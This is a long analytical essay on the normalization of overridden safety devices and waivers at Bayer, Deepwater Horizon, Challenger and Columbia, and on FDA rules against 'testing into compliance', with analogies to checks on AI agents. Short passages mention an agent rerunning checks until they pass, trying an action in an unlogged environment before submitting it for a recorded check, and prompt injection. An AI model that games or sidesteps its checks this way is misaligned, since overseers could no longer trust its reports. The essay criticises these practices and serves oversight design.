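The crew had believed there was little methomyl in the system because the centrifuges, which should have been collecting methomyl crystals, were empty. But the wrong mix of solvents had kept the methomyl dissolved, so the waste contained up to 40% of it instead of the usual 22% or so. Four laboratory samples over two days had shown too much methomyl further upstream, but the staff hadn't reviewed the results. The uncrystallized methomyl also raised the liquid level, which set off high-level alarms on the centrifuges. Operators thought the alarms came from an electrical fault and bypassed that interlock too.

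The usual workaround let operators start 5 to 10 degrees early, but this time the vessel was about 70 degrees too cold. Because operators had bypassed the interlock, it allowed the feed in both cases. If engineers had lowered its limit to, say, 125 °C after a safety review, it would have allowed the usual early start and still blocked the feed that day, though a stronger heater would have been an even better solution.

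The heater supplied no heat that day, because somebody had left its steam valve closed. The operator saw the temperature rising and thought the heater was working, but the heat came from the reaction. The weak heater contributed to the accident by making the bypass a routine practice.

The Board's accounts conflict on how much Bayer's managers knew about the bypassing. In a statement on testimony to Congress, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2009) quoted its chairman, John Bresland, as saying that the practice was "longstanding and was known to Bayer managers and engineers", and that management had long known about the undersized heater. The final report of 2011 found that management was too far removed from operations to know about the bypassing. But in the Board's press release for that report, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the head of investigations said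 that operators had done it before "with managers' knowledge".

The evidence may conflict partly because it concerns different managers. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer removed the supervisors who worked alongside each crew, so earlier managers may have known things that later ones didn't. At least some supervisors must have known that operators bypassed safety devices, since they left their accounts open for that purpose. It remains unsettled whether anyone senior knew about this particular interlock.

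Staff had recorded very little of this. The crew's electronic log had no entry for the missing solvent, and the night shift didn't tell the day shift that it had started filling the treater. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that proper handovers would most likely have prevented the accident. Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis had assumed that the interlocks would be active and therefore rated the protection as adequate. The analysis team had noticed that operators could make unauthorized changes to the old control system, but made no recommendation about it.

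After a fatal explosion at the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks to cover temporary bypasses during startup. Fifteen years later, operators were still bypassing an interlock at startup without proper control. Bayer never rebuilt the unit after the 2008 explosion, and the Board recommended that the company's hazard analyses examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing each safeguard.

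### The gas monitors that staff thought were working

The insecticide unit used methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A tank of it stood about 70 feet from the treater. The explosion didn't damage the tank, but investigators couldn't rule out a release from broken pipes.

An analyzer was supposed to test the air at 16 points around the unit every two minutes. It malfunctioned in May 2008 and stopped recording about two weeks before the explosion. Technicians hadn't repaired it when the crew restarted the unit, and the pre-startup review didn't list a working analyzer as a requirement.

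Staff in Bayer's emergency center didn't know that the analyzer was out of service. They expected it to sound an alarm if it detected methyl isocyanate, so when they heard no alarm, they concluded that the explosion hadn't released any or that the fire was destroying it. Bayer's incident commander told a local fire chief that, according to the air monitoring, the fire was consuming everything and residents didn't need to stay indoors. Two monitors at the edge of the site were working, but the nearer one was more than 800 feet away, and neither could reliably detect such a release. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no reliable data for determining what the explosion had released.

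The staff had treated a missing result as a pass, much as GitHub reports "Success" for some jobs that never ran. Of the three accidents, this is the clearest case where one accurate entry, "analyzer out of service", would have corrected a dangerous belief, as long as the emergency center could see it.

### Inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig owned by Transocean, working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, gas and oil surged up from the well and exploded, killing eleven people. According to the National Academies, the rig had 27 combustible gas detectors, each with its own audible and visual alarm.

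Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that the crew had set the fire alarm system to "inhibited". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), a problem would still appear on the control panel, but the general alarm wouldn't sound throughout the rig. Williams had discovered this about a year before the accident. He was told that nobody, from the offshore installation manager down, wanted false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He testified that he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

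PBS NewsHour's headline, *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010), overstates this testimony, because an inhibited detector could still warn the people watching the panel. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defends the practice on those grounds. Welding smoke or steam from a shower can set off a detector, and it makes sense for someone to investigate before waking the whole crew.

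The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that a number of gas detectors were "bypassed or inoperable" at the time. The crew had also bypassed a system that cut off electrical power when safety features of the ventilation failed. The system was meant to prevent a spark from igniting flammable gas that might get into an enclosed space. Williams recalled a supervisor saying that crews had bypassed the system for five years, and that Transocean's other rigs did the same. The newspaper described the system as a gas valve, but the Coast Guard helped run the hearings, so its description is probably more accurate. The claims about the five years and the other rigs are second-hand.

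Transocean disputed the testimony, saying that the bridge monitored the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms, that they all worked, and that the crew had bypassed none of them. But it also said that a worker on the bridge controlled the general alarm so that it wouldn't sound unnecessarily, and argued that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. Both sides therefore described a system in which a person had to decide whether to sound the general alarm, but they disagreed about whether that was dangerous and whether any detectors were out of action altogether.

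With the automatic alarm inhibited, the rig relied on the bridge crew to sound the general alarm. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody sounded the general alarm after two detectors had activated, although the rig's procedure required it. MarineLink reported that Transocean's own investigation found the crew did activate the alarm "in the explosions and fire", which may refer to a later moment.

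Nobody shut down the engines either, although they could ignite gas drawn in through their air inlets. The detectors at the inlets were set to alert the bridge but not to stop the engines, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to stop them manually. The Coast Guard doesn't describe this setting as a bypass, but it may have mattered more than the inhibited alarms, because the bridge received these warnings and nobody acted on them.

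The Coast Guard thought an immediate engine shutdown could possibly have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But the first explosion happened on the drill floor, near where all 11 victims were last seen, and the Coast Guard believed it fatally injured the workers there. An engine shutdown therefore might not have saved any of them. An earlier general alarm could have given some people time to move, although the drill crew already knew the well was out of control.

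No gas alarm on the rig could have prevented the blowout itself, because detectors on deck could only respond once gas had reached the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that oil and gas had flowed from the reservoir for almost an hour without anyone noticing.

Transocean released an inspection report, dated a week before the accident, that listed the fire and gas detection systems as "in good condition". A detector can be in good condition and still be inhibited, so that entry could have been accurate even if half of the detectors were inhibited. ProgramBusiness reported that the company also pointed out that the Coast Guard had certified the rig seven months earlier. The Coast Guard described its examinations of the rig as limited.

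The investigators recommended more detailed international guidance on gas alarms, including which shutdowns should follow automatically when a detector finds gas in a vital area.

### How far better records could have helped

A register would have shown a different pattern in each case:

| | Sterigenics | Bayer CropScience | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people overrode the device | They misunderstood the hazard | The heater was too weak | False alarms disturbed sleep |
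| How long it lasted | One cycle | Repeated at startups | At least about a year |
| What a register could have shown | One entry with a mistaken reason | The same interlock and reason at many startups | An open entry with no end date |
| What would have fixed the cause | Training and a gas monitor | A stronger heater | Fewer false alarms |

At Sterigenics, a record made after the fact would have been useless, because the technician opened the door within minutes. A written reason could have helped only if someone else had read it beforehand. A senior engineer would have immediately spotted the mistake in "The chamber is empty, so there is no gas to wash out." A second signature from the maintenance team might not have helped, because the misunderstanding was common among the staff. The same problem arises when a developer lets a coding agent delete a database in the mistaken belief that a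 backup exists. The deletion is dangerous even if the approval is genuine and the record is accurate. Checking directly for the backup would be more reliable than getting a second approval from someone who shares the belief.

A register would have helped Bayer the most. A list of startups with the entry "temperature interlock bypassed, heater too weak" would have shown what needed repair. The hazard analysis team would also have learned from it that the interlock wasn't always active. But the entries would have been useful only if operators had used their own accounts, because every bypass through an open supervisor account looks like the supervisor's decision.

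Even so, a register wouldn't have guaranteed a repair. If managers already knew about the heater, as Bresland testified, they lacked the will or the money to fix it. Written entries might have made the problem harder to ignore, but the laboratory results were also on record, and no one read them or acted on them.

On Deepwater Horizon, the people with authority over the alarms apparently knew about the inhibition, and Williams had complained about it. They would have learned little from another record, but it would have been more useful to inspectors and to Transocean's managers on shore, who could have asked why a temporary measure had no end date. A count of false alarms for each detector could also have shown which ones to repair, move or replace.

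Inhibiting an alarm that is often wrong is the most defensible of the three choices, because people stop responding to constant false alarms. The crew could have kept the detectors active and sent their alarms only to people on duty. But that requires someone who is awake, knows what to do, and has the authority to do it. A team that mutes notifications from an agent's checks needs the same arrangement.

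### The bypasses that ended harmlessly

Investigators study accidents, so their reports leave out nearly all the bypasses that ended harmlessly. The Bayer report mentions earlier startups with the interlock bypassed only because a later one ended in an explosion, and it doesn't give the number of earlier ones. Whether one in five such startups ended in an explosion or one in 100, the account of the explosion would read much the same.

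The three cases are good evidence of how an override can let a danger through, but they can't show how often that happens or how many overrides were right because the device was faulty or the shutdown unnecessary. To estimate either, a company would have to record every bypass, including the uneventful ones, and investigate a sample.

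## Waivers and closed problem reports before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in 2003, along with all seven crew members on each. Before each accident, engineers and managers had analyzed in writing the fault that later destroyed the shuttle, formally classified it, and signed approvals to keep flying. Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the Challenger records.

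### Damaged seals and a launch constraint

Two booster rockets helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Thiokol built the rockets' motors in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

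On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring in one of the boosters by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported the erosion at NASA headquarters' readiness review for the next flight. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, didn't enter it in the center's problem-tracking system.

In December 1982, Marshall accepted that pressure could bend the joints between segments far enough to make the backup ring useless. It changed the joints' rating from "Criticality 1R", for parts with a backup, to "Criticality 1", for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA required most systems to survive a single failure, so the joints now needed a waiver. Headquarters signed one in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers later told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied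 any connection.

After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Based on that 5% margin, Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a rocket nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and had apparently never sealed. The backup ring had held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint remained in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it wouldn't happen on the next flight.

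### Six waivers

Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and O-rings eroded on four of them. Each waiver covered a single flight, so it expired sooner than many refinery bypass permits. But Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, could waive it without anyone else's agreement.

Mulloy testified that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the readiness review and showing that it was within past experience. On that reading, a constraint didn't require a repair.

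NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, from the contractors through Marshall and the shuttle program manager to headquarters. In July 1985, headquarters heard about the nozzle joint and a proposed remedy, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the launch constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing. A NASA rule required Marshall to tell the program manager about launch constraints, and Marshall hadn't done so. Before the Challenger launch, the program manager, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters didn't know the constraint existed.

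The remedy was to raise the pressure of the leak test that crews ran after assembling a joint. At the old pressure of 100 psi, the putty in front of an O-ring could hold back the air, so a joint could pass even if its ring didn't seal. Marshall raised the pressure to 200 psi to blow through the putty, but the holes this made gave hot gas a path to the ring at ignition. Nozzle joints had shown damage on 12% of flights when crews tested at 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. By the July briefing, crews had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody told the head of space flight that the remedy was already in use or that it probably made holes in the putty.

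The constraint Marshall recorded also covered only the nozzle joint, while the joint that failed on Challenger was between two motor segments. When commissioner Sally Ride asked why the segment joints had no constraint, Mulloy answered that he hadn't really thought about it. Even so, enforcing the nozzle constraint would have grounded the shuttle until somebody fixed the nozzle joint or showed that it was safe.

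### How an unsolved problem was marked closed

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including plans for future tests. Thiokol sent Marshall its closure request with a note that a full solution was still some time away. When the Commission asked Russell why anyone would close a problem while still trying to fix it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

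Marshall's tracking system recorded "contractor closure received" on December 18 and "problem is considered closed" on January 23, five days before the Challenger launch. Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request to close the problem and that the staff who ran the system had made these entries by mistake. They also said the quality representative didn't raise the problem at the readiness reviews because the system showed it as closed.

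The dates only partly support this explanation. Headquarters held its readiness review on January 15, eight days before the entry marking the problem closed. Staff may have treated the December entry as a closure, but it recorded only Thiokol's request for one. Mulloy also testified that the constraint was still in force for Challenger and that he had waived it, but the Commission found no record of such a waiver.

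Nearly every other step left a document, and several of those documents were wrong or left out something important:

| Document | What it stated | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Most problem reports after 1982 | The segment joints were Criticality 1R, with a backup | They had been Criticality 1 since December 1982 |
| Headquarters review, February 1985 | Damage was acceptable, partly because of the backup ring | The segment joints' official rating since 1982 assumed that the backup could fail, and an earlier 18-page analysis had warned about cold |
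| Headquarters review, July 1985 | A higher test pressure would cure the nozzle erosion | All four nozzle joints tested that way had eroded |
| Tracking system, January 1986 | The O-ring problem was closed | Engineers were still looking for a solution |

The last entry made an unresolved problem look resolved, because a reader couldn't tell this closure from an ordinary one. "Closed" normally meant that somebody had fixed the problem and verified the fix, but here it meant only that Thiokol had asked to stop reporting on it.

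### Vaughan's account, step by step

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA and Thiokol went through repeatedly:

1. Engineers see a signal of danger, such as a burned O-ring.
2. They analyse it, and the group formally judges the risk acceptable.
3. The shuttle flies and nothing terrible happens.
4. The damage becomes part of normal experience, and the group compares the next signal with this new baseline instead of with the original design.

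The original design allowed no gas to reach the rings. By 1984, NASA accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches. In January 1985, on the coldest flight yet, gas blew past primary rings, and Thiokol called this "not desirable" but "acceptable". A primary ring failed completely on the April flight, and NASA kept launching. Each decision went only a little beyond the previous one, but together they took NASA far from the original design. Commissioner Richard Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because after each safe flight people believed they could lower their standards a little.

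Vaughan's most distinctive claim is that people followed the rules. They held the required reviews, wrote up their reasons and obtained the signatures, and through this normal procedure they departed from the original engineering standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) summarises this as a process that "does not require villains". If she is right, requiring people to document their overrides won't prevent a similar drift from the standard, since much of the drift at NASA happened through documented decisions.

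### Did managers knowingly take the risk?

Others think that managers knew the joints were dangerous and flew anyway to keep to the schedule. The Commission leaned this way in places. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The words in brackets matter because a manager who should have known may still have sincerely believed that the joints were safe, as Vaughan argues.

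In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned the company's head of engineering in writing that they risked losing a flight and its crew without a dedicated team to fix the joints. By December, a colleague believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol's management then overruled its own engineers and reversed the recommendation. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management did so to accommodate a major customer. The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the dispute.

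But there is also good evidence that many people believed the joints were safe enough. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every earlier case of O-ring damage and recommended that flights continue. Managers hiding a known danger would hardly have done that. The Commission concluded, from testimony and letters written at the time, that Marshall's project managers believed there was ample margin to fly with erosion. Several of them also expected the backup ring to work in all but the worst cases, despite the joints' official rating. Even Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying under conditions like those of earlier flights.

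People mostly followed the rules before the Challenger accident. The Commission found that the readiness reviews followed the prescribed procedure. However, Marshall broke the rule on reporting launch constraints. Some staff may have been unsure what they had to report, because the requirements were spread over many documents and a 1983 revision had removed flight safety problems from the reports the program manager received.

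Vaughan's account therefore fits the years up to mid-1985 better than the rival one. Pressure explains more of the last two months, when Thiokol requested a closure because Marshall wanted one and then withdrew its advice against launching. Pressure can also reinforce normalization, because a manager with a schedule to keep has a reason to find a familiar risk acceptable.

### Columbia's waivers

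The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever engineers couldn't redesign or replace an item, so a waiver didn't necessarily mean that anyone had been careless. But NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers unreviewed for ten years, so nobody could say whether the reasons for the oldest ones still held.

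More waivers don't always mean more danger. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that a review after the Columbia accident reduced the total, including waivers on less critical items, from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands of the deleted waivers covered parts that no longer flew, parts that had since been redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied, and others were duplicates. These waivers were still harmful, because managers had to find the serious risks among them. According to Kelly, an independent team had warned after an engine malfunction in 1999 that NASA's waivers made accepted risks "invisible".

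The Board recommended moving control of waivers from the people who ran the flights to an independent engineering authority. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as explaining, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Mulloy's six waivers are a good reason for that change.

### How foam strikes became routine

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding such debris, but the tank shed foam on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank.

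When a piece of this ramp came off in 1983, NASA declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA closed the anomaly after repairing the shuttle's damaged tiles, but recorded no correction to the foam in the closing documents. Around 1990, NASA began to call foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning damage to be repaired between flights.

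After another large piece of foam came off in June 1992, one office closed its report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another closed its own by saying the foam was not a safety issue. Only the first office acknowledged a danger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, people at NASA increasingly blurred the distinction between an accepted risk and something that was not a safety issue over the next decade.

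In October 2002, a piece of the ramp hit one of the boosters. The team that studied launch photographs recommended declaring an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier loss it knew of from that ramp. Managers instead assigned an "action", a request to find the cause and propose a fix. An action didn't have to be complete before the next launch, and the deadline for this one slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. The rules didn't require actions to be discussed at Columbia's readiness review, and nobody raised the incident there.

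NASA's main problem database included only the foam strikes that the agency had declared anomalies. Reclassified strikes stayed on file elsewhere, but anyone who used the database to look for a trend would have undercounted foam strikes.

The managers were under schedule pressure here too. If NASA had delayed the next flight past early December 2002, the crew on the space station would have exceeded its 180-day limit, and a major part of the station would have launched late. The Board thought this had probably influenced the managers' decision, and that the managers had also grown used to foam loss over many flights.

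### What would count against the idea

Engineers working on a new vehicle have to revise their expectations as they collect data, and some early warnings turn out to be false alarms. Relaxing a limit can therefore be part of ordinary learning. The term "normalization of deviance" is useful only if it distinguishes limits that people relaxed because they understood the problem better from limits they relaxed because nothing had gone wrong yet.

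The case for flying after the October 2002 foam strike belongs to the second kind. The argument on a briefing slide was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But NASA had no evidence that the ramp had lost any foam on most of those flights, so those flights couldn't show what happens when it does. The Board later found that pieces of the ramp had come off at least six times by then. With six losses and no disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 39% per loss, at the 95% confidence level. An impact test on the wing would have been far more informative, and the Board ran one after the accident.

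Vaughan's account would be weaker if NASA had kept its original limits through many safe flights, or had relaxed them only after tests that explained the damage. It would also be weaker if private letters had shown that managers never believed their own written reasons. NASA did run some O-ring tests, including the one behind the 0.095-inch figure, but it kept flying after damage that the tests hadn't predicted.

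It is harder to show that the idea can predict an accident. In 1988, 15 years before the Columbia accident, an outside committee criticised NASA's waivers because the written reasons for keeping risky parts seemed biased toward proving the design safe. The committee was right about this general weakness, but nobody could have used its finding to predict which of about 3,000 waived items would cause the next accident.

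The Columbia investigation doesn't provide an independent test either, because the investigators knew what pattern to look for and already knew the outcome. They studied normalization of deviance in both accidents, according to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put Vaughan on the programme of one of its hearings.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

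Like the Bayer report, studies of the two shuttle accidents mostly leave out risks that people accepted without harm. In the debate on the evening before Challenger's launch, managers also left out the flights without O-ring damage. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather.

With every flight included, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage or heating in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected is about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. The O-rings were at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

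The Commission's 20 warm flights include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The Commission therefore counted a missing result as an undamaged joint, though this barely affects the conclusion of its comparison.

The Columbia investigators noticed a similar risk of misreading the records. Five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp had happened on Columbia, probably, the Board concluded, because cameras had photographed the ramp area on more of that shuttle's missions. They had photographed it on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and on only 14 of Discovery's 30.

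A fair test of Vaughan's idea would start with all the anomalies that NASA accepted, including the harmless ones. People who didn't know the outcomes would judge whether NASA had relaxed each limit because it understood the problem better or only because past flights had succeeded. Researchers could then compare how often the two groups of anomalies later caused serious trouble. NASA's files might not support such a study, since the problem database left out the reclassified foam strikes.

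### Outside spaceflight and in AI

Outside spaceflight, writers have mostly used "normalization of deviance" to explain individual cases. The term fits the Bayer operators who got used to bypassing the temperature interlock, but that case also came to light through an explosion. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* applies the term to technology companies, including an otherwise pleasant employer that loses perhaps half of its new hires within a year and regards this as normal. The anecdote is plausible, but if the term covers any habit that surprises outsiders, almost no evidence could show that it doesn't apply.

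Recent applications to AI argue by analogy. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Willison worries that people will ignore the danger as long as no such attack has caused a major public loss. This fits Vaughan's third step, a risky flight that ends well, but Willison is raising a concern about the future, not measuring how people's standards have changed.

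*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* goes further and describes AI development as already in this condition. It takes four mechanisms from earlier studies of organisational failure, including regulators' loss of independence from the companies they oversee. Those studies also looked mainly at failures.

Records of agent checks could provide a better test of normalization. If it is occurring, people should override a particular kind of failure more often after earlier overrides of it have ended harmlessly, even though the agent's actions have become no safer. The decline in refusals among Anthropic's testers isn't enough to show normalization, because people who had stopped reading the prompts would also refuse less often. The engineers Vaughan studied, by contrast, had read the warnings closely and written down why they accepted them.

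## Retesting failed samples in drug laboratories

Before a drug company sells a batch of tablets, its laboratory tests a sample. The sample might have to contain between 90% and 110% of the amount of active ingredient on the label. A measurement of 89% would then fall outside the limits, which is called an out-of-specification result. This result corresponds to a failed verdict on an agent's action, and the decision to release or reject the batch corresponds to the disposition.

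Every measurement has some error, so an analyst can sincerely believe that a failed result was a mistake and run the test again. Another test also costs little, while the batch can be worth a great deal of money. BioPharm International describes the abuse as testing until one sample falls within the limits and then accepting the whole batch on that one pass. The industry calls this "testing into compliance", and rerunning an agent check until it passes is the same practice.

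### Barr's two-out-of-three rule

Barr Laboratories made about 60 drug products in New York and New Jersey. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised its testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government then sued. In February 1993, Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey issued an opinion in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* that became the standard reference on retesting.

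Barr had at first simply rejected failed results when a retest passed, usually without investigating or without writing the investigation down. By the time of the hearings, it had a procedure for chemical tests:

1. The laboratory looked for a mistake, and if it found one, it discarded the failed result.
2. If it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample.
3. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits.

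If the lower limit is 90, results of 89, 91 and 91 pass because they average 90.3, so Barr could release the batch. But a laboratory would also expect results this close together from a batch whose true value is slightly below 90. One witness called it a "real gamble" to assume the true value was 91. Barr pointed out that other companies used the same procedure, and Wolin answered that a common practice can still break the rules.

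### What the court required

Wolin held that a laboratory must start investigating a failed result before it retests. The analyst must tell a supervisor, and the two must review the notebook, calculations and instrument and record what they find, even if they never identify a cause. Any retesting must follow a procedure that specifies in advance when testing stops.

Companies should generally avoid averaging test results, because an average can hide a failed result among passing ones. Wolin made an exception for microbiological tests, which vary so much that an average is often more informative than a single result. A company also needs evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative before it can take a fresh one from the batch, and repeated failures alone aren't enough.

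Barr used results from past batches to show that its manufacturing processes worked, and the government objected that Barr had left out failures. Wolin ruled that a company may exclude a result only if an investigation shows that an analyst or operator made an error. If passing retests only cast doubt on a failure, the company must still count it. The company must also explain any batch missing from the series. An agent team could apply the same rules to its own failure statistics.

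The government argued that one failed result should be enough to reject a batch unless the company could invalidate that result, and its expert applied this even to one bad tablet in a million. Wolin called that position extreme and left the number of retests to scientific judgement. His opinion suggests that three passes out of four, or five out of six, can't overcome a failure, but that seven out of eight possibly could.

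The government asked for the recall of 15 batches, and Wolin ordered the recall of 12. One contained aspirin and codeine. Of the first ten tablets tested, one had only 64.8% of the codeine it should have had. Barr then tested 50 more, and all of them passed. The test measures how much tablets differ from one another, so the 50 passing results don't contradict the low one.

After an AI agent fails a check, people can rerun either the check or the agent. Rerunning the check on the same action can show that the first result was unreliable. Rerunning the agent produces a new action, like taking another tablet from the bottle. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 60 runs, the 59 good runs don't make that failure a false alarm.

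### The FDA's current procedure

The FDA took 13 years to turn the ruling into final guidance, as Burgess (2013), in *Calculating the Reportable Result from Retest Data*, notes. The current version is the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). It covers chemical tests and consists of recommendations, though many of them explain binding regulations. A failed result goes through these steps:

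1. The analyst keeps the test solutions and tells the supervisor, who checks the method, the raw data, the calculations, the instruments and the chemicals. They can run the same solution again if they suspect, say, a brief instrument fault.
2. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory invalidates the result and a retest replaces it. The original data stay on file with a signed explanation.
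3. If there isn't, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a wider investigation that includes the production records. It may call for retests, preferably by a second analyst who is at least as experienced as the first.
4. The laboratory reports every result, passing or failing, and the quality unit decides what to do with the batch.

A written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the laboratory may not change that number in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last permitted retest, the company has to reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. After a rejection, it may run as many tests as it likes to find the cause, because no later result can reverse the rejection.

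Another rule is that an analyst who notices an error during a test, such as spilling some of the solution, should record it immediately and not finish the test just to see the result. Otherwise the analyst could keep a pass but blame the error for a fail. A team that runs agent checks has the same problem when a test machine malfunctions, so it should decide whether the run counts before anyone sees the result.

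The FDA also says the quality unit needs the individual results, because an average can hide the variation among them. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. The first set tends to confirm the failure, while the second suggests that the measurements may be unreliable.

### Failures caused by the test

Some failures are test errors, and a rule that made every failure final would force laboratories to destroy good medicine. According to BioPharm International, about 5% of lots and tests could plausibly fall outside the limits even when the product meets its specification. The same objection applies to treating every failed agent check as final.

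The procedure lets a laboratory set aside a failed result if it can identify the error. Wolin spared a batch of the thyroid drug propylthiouracil because Barr had documented the analyst's suspected errors and retested with the correct standards. He spared another batch because the analysts hadn't followed the test protocol and Barr had investigated thoroughly.

If nobody can find the cause of a failed result, the company may still release the batch, but the result remains valid. In the FDA's example, the first test gives 89.5% against a lower limit of 90%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, the production records show nothing unusual, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result didn't reflect the batch's true quality. Releasing the batch overrides the failed result, but the record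 is sound because anyone who reads the file can still see the failure.

Some laboratories have tried to treat unexplained failures as explained ones. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory* reports that in 2025 the FDA criticised a contract laboratory for repeatedly naming "unknown laboratory error" as the cause of failed results. Because this did not identify a cause, those failures should have stayed in the count. According to the warning letter itself, FDA's *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025), the laboratory had accepted an unsupported cause in at least five investigations.

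The procedure is still biased towards passing, because laboratories look for mistakes mostly after a failure. A wrong dilution can make a bad batch look good, but usually nobody investigates a result that passes comfortably. The FDA reduces this bias somewhat by advising caution about results that only just pass. It also treats frequent laboratory errors as a problem the company must fix.

Strict rules about failures can also discourage testing. At an industry workshop after the Barr ruling, former FDA official Joel Davis warned that companies might cut back on optional tests so that inspectors couldn't misinterpret the results, according to the Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. Penalising an agent team for every recorded failure would also give it a reason to run fewer checks.

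### Keeping the first result on file

Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, which covers electronic records, requires companies to keep secure, time-stamped audit trails (eCFR, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*). The computer itself logs every entry, change and deletion in the audit trail, and "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes.

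The clause dates from 1997. In a blog post for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, Buta considers it one of the most poorly implemented requirements. Many teams assume it is enough to log who changed a record and when, but an entry that reads "result edited by J. Smith, 14:05" is of little use if the old result is gone.

In separate guidance, the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and did not intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement while it reconsidered the rules. The manufacturing regulations separately require laboratories to keep complete data from all tests, which limits the effect of not enforcing the clause.

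The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) regulations apply to computers. Even when a laboratory invalidates a result for good reason, the quality unit must receive the original result along with the justification. Laboratories should save data after each step instead of at the end of a series, and must account for aborted runs. The person who administers the system should be independent of the people whose results it holds. The FDA also objects to shared logins, such as the open supervisor accounts at Bayer's pesticide plant.

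One form of testing into compliance happens before the official test. Laboratories often check that an instrument is working by running a known solution through it. Some used the real sample for these trial runs and so learned whether it would pass before they recorded an official result. An agent team could do the same by trying an action in an unlogged practice environment and submitting it to the recorded check only after it passed. The FDA expects laboratories to keep the data from every run, including obvious errors.

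### Warning letters from 2026

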